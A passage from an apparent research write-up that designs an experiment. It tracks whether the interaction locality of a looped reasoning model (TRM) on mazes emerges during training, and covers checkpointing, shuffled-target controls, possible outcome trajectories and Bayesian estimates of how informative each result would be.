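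Even this schedule could miss a rapid change. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), a looped transformer that had already learned chains of 20 steps needed as few as 50 further training steps to exceed 90% on chains of 21. If a curve jumps between two checkpoints, the experimenter can repeat the run and save a checkpoint at every training step between them. The repeat should use the same type of GPU, because Sesodia and colleagues found that runs with the same seed diverged within a few hundred steps on different types.

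TRM also has two sets of weights at every step. The optimizer updates one set, and evaluation uses a running average of it. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026) describes this averaging as a way to prevent sharp collapses. In the runs by Glass and colleagues, each step kept 99.9% of the previous average. If the average starts from the initial weights, they still make up about 61% of it at step 500 (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). An early change could then appear in the averaged network hundreds of steps late and much more smoothly than it happened. Saving both sets at all 116 checkpoints would take about 6 gigabytes per run.

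At each checkpoint, the experimenter would measure:

- **Finite-noise reach.** Use the same mazes, cells and noise vectors throughout, with the noise scaled to the activations. Record locality with and without the disturbed cell, the total movement, and the change in the solver's answer.
- **Spread across cycles.** Disturb H in one cycle and record it in a later one. Miyanishi and Morimura chose which cycle to analyse from the way the trained network's states converge. Choosing again at every checkpoint could create a change in the curve, so the choice should stay fixed.
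- **Jacobian kernels.** In the released TRM, the Jacobian locality on mazes is 0.701 for H and 0.576 for L, the same order as under patching. If both measures reflect one mechanism, that order should appear at about the same time in both.
- **SAE features.** Fit one crosscoder to all the checkpoints, so that a rotating feature doesn't look like a new one, and compare the effect of removing its features with that of removing random ones.

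### The control runs

The controls would be the network at step 0 and random weights rescaled to match each later checkpoint. Comparing hashes of the saved files would reveal any duplicates.

The most informative control is a run on shuffled targets. Each training maze would keep its walls, start and exit, but the path markings would move to an equal number of randomly chosen open cells. These cells would stay fixed throughout training and rotate with the maze in its rotated copies. The network could then fit the targets only by memorising them. Locality would still be measured using neighbourhoods along the true path, so that the scores remain comparable.

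This run has to fit its training mazes about as well as the ordinary run, or the comparison would mix the effect of the task with the effect of learning less. The network might also use its loops differently. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) found that how a looped transformer's states converge depends on the training pressure, not on recurrence itself.

### Eight outcomes

The table refers to the locality of H within a cycle, leaving out the disturbed cell. Several outcomes can occur together.

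| Trajectory | What it supports | Rival explanation that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Flat from step 0 | Training did not create the pattern | The network came to rely on a pattern that the architecture supplies |
| Rises before accuracy | One part of the solution forms before the rest | Growing weights, or the rising learning rate at the start of training |
| Rises with accuracy | Locality has some connection with solving mazes | A third change causes both |
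| Rises after accuracy | The first successful solver did not need the pattern | The pattern belongs to a later mechanism that replaced the first |
| Falls from a high start | Training spreads information more widely | Larger weights spread any disturbance more widely |
| Rises equally with shuffled targets | The pattern is not specific to finding routes | It belongs to a real mechanism for storing any answer cell by cell |
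| Rises, then vanishes | The pattern had a temporary role, or another mechanism took over | It was a by-product of early training and never had a role |
| Differs between seeds | Solving mazes does not require this pattern | Different networks do the same job in different ways |

The locality of TRM's L state seems quite likely to start high and fall during training. Its final value, 0.032, is so close to an even spread that it can hardly have risen, and skip connections could make the untrained network local.

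The shuffled-target result is easy to misread because an equal rise in both runs would count against a mechanism for finding routes but would fit a storage mechanism well. If H stores the answer cell by cell, it should do so whether the answer is a route or an arbitrary set of cells. The experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which mechanism the signature is supposed to indicate.

When locality and accuracy rise together, it helps to look for a period when accuracy on new puzzles falls while accuracy on training puzzles keeps rising. This happened in Glass and colleagues' runs training TRM on Sudoku, where accuracy on new puzzles fell from an average of 88.3% at the best checkpoint to 77.3% at the end. If locality also fell over this period, that would connect it with solving new puzzles, but if it kept rising, it would more likely reflect how well the network fits the training puzzles.

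Differences between seeds need similar care, since one run may be further along than another. Plotting locality against the loss as well as the training step would help test this. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) tracked language models that can vary how often they repeat each layer, and found that they began to loop more at roughly the same validation loss in every configuration (3.27 ± 0.59), though that is a wide range for a loss.

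Networks that answer equally well can also differ internally. Sesodia and colleagues probed three successful seeds of a model that loops two layers sixteen times. Two seeds moved through the ring at about one node per loop. In the third, the final answer became readable by loop 10, but the nodes for steps 2 to 7 never became readable. A researcher who probed only the third seed would probably have concluded that the architecture doesn't solve the task step by step. A missing pattern in one seed is therefore weak evidence about the others, and each seed needs its own interventions.

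### How far a result should change our minds

Barez and colleagues distinguish between using training dynamics to explain how mechanisms form and using them to answer questions about the model itself, for instance by choosing between competing explanations. Any of the eight outcomes would help explain how mechanisms form. To help choose between two explanations, an outcome has to be much more likely under one than under the other.

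Suppose we start with even odds that interaction locality is the signature of a mechanism and not a post-hoc statistic. The probabilities here are only illustrative. We expect locality to rise during training with probability 0.9 if it is a mechanism and 0.6 if it is a statistic, since many statistics drift upwards too. After seeing a rise, the probability of a mechanism is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60

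Seeing a rise would increase the probability only from 50% to 60%. Seeing no rise would be more informative, lowering it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%.

Extra seeds provide less evidence than independent tests would, because they share an architecture, a dataset and a learning-rate schedule. If one of these makes a post-hoc statistic rise in the first of five runs, it will probably do so in the other four, and the probability stays close to 0.60. If the five rises were independent pieces of evidence, they would multiply the odds by 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 and bring the probability to 0.88.

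A stricter prediction does much better. Before training, the experimenter could commit to a joint pattern that has to appear in at least four of five seeds:

- Locality, leaving out the disturbed cell, rises above its value at step 0 and above its value in rescaled random networks.
- It rises by more than it does with shuffled targets.
- Most of the rise comes before or during the rise in valid paths.
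- Disturbing H at one cell comes to change the answer at neighbouring cells more than at distant ones.

A real mechanism could easily fail one of these conditions, so we might give the whole pattern a probability of 0.6 under a mechanism. A post-hoc statistic could meet any one of them by accident but would rarely meet all four, so we might give it 0.05. If the pattern appears, the probability of a mechanism becomes

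0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05) = 0.92

If it doesn't appear, the probability falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.95) = 0.30. This is a smaller drop than the number of failed conditions might suggest, because the prediction was hard to satisfy.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.05 chance that a post-hoc statistic would produce the pattern. If that chance were 0.2, the same success would raise our credence only to 0.75. We could roughly estimate the true rate by running the analysis on quantities that almost certainly play no part in the solution, such as the locality of random directions in H.

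The 0.05 also assumes that the experimenter fixed the pattern beforehand. Two states, several measurements and eight possible trajectories give the experimenter many patterns to choose from afterwards. If a post-hoc statistic has an independent 5% chance of matching each of 20 patterns, it will match at least one 64% of the time, slightly more often than it would produce a simple rise.
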